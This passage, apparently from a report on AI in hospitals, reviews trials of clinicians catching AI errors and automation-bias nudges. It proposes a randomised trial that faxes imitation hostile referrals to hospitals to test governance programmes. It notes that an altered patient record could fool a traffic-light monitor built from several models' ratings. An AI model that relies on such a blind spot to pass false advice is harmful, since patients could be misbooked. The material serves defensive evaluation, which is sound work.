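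There is better evidence that clinicians can correct ordinary AI mistakes when checking is their main task. The review *For the record*, which covers software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Clinicians in one simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Omissions were harder to spot than wrong statements.

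*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a trial in which general cardiologists judged that 6.5% of an AI system's responses contained clinically significant invented details. They identified most of these, and the cardiologists and AI together made fewer errors overall. But the cardiologists often described the invented details as mild, such as assuming a patient's sex. An attacker would choose a more harmful falsehood and try to make it plausible.

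Hospitals could help doctors decide when to look more closely at AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. The intervention told doctors how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test and showed a traffic-light signal beside each recommendation, based on three other language models' ratings of the recommendation's accuracy.

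Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or quite small. The traffic light may also work less well against an attack than against an error by one model. If somebody has altered the patient's record, all the models that read it may be wrong, and the light could be green beside a false recommendation.

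For serious decisions, a hospital could also ask for the doctor's own view before showing her the AI's, and give her time to compare the two. The trials above did not test this against attacks.

### Whether governance reduces harm

These studies test models, filters or individual clinicians. None compares the outcomes of attacks on hospitals with and without a governance programme, so they cannot show whether committees, inventories, red teams and incident plans together reduce harm.

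Comparing hospitals' incident records would be misleading, because good governance can also help a hospital notice more attacks. Suppose two hospitals each face ten attacks in a year. The one with good governance notices six and stops five of them before they affect a patient, while the other notices one and stops none. Their records would show six attacks at the first hospital and one at the second, although the first protected its patients better. Hospitals that invest in governance may also have more money and better security staff, so even an accurate count of harm would not isolate the effect of governance.

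Randomisation would deal with the second problem, but real attacks are probably too rare to use as a trial's outcome. If one hospital in 200 suffered a harmful attack each year and governance halved that rate, a one-year trial would need about 9,400 hospitals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

In a practical trial, researchers would send imitation attacks to hospitals that had agreed to take part. They could recruit 60 hospitals that use the same referral tool and randomly assign 30 to start a full programme immediately, perhaps the one in the Health Sector Coordinating Council's governance guide. The other 30 would continue as usual and start a year later. Six months after the first group starts, an independent team would fax each hospital ten hostile referrals for invented patients, mixed in with the normal post.

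The testers would not know which hospitals had the programme, and the clerks would not know when the letters were coming. Some attacks should be of kinds that the programme prepares for and others should be new, because a programme that stops only familiar attacks is worth less. For each letter, the researchers would record four things:

- whether the tool gave the wrong urgency
- whether anyone noticed, and how long it took
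- whether the hospital made a booking that would have harmed a real patient
- whether staff found the other hostile letters after discovering one

The trial should be judged on the third result, because a hospital might notice more attacks without preventing more harm. If 40% of the letters led to a harmful booking in ordinary hospitals and 25% did in those with the programme, about 150 independent letters in each group would be enough to detect the difference. But letters to the same hospital are not independent, because the same clerks process them using the same settings. With moderate similarity within hospitals, each group would need about 280 letters, so 30 hospitals per group with ten letters each would be just enough.

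The researchers would also have to measure the programme's burden on hospitals, including staff hours, false alarms and delays to genuine referrals. Someone at each hospital would hold the list of invented patients and cancel their bookings the same day, so that none of them took an appointment from a real patient.
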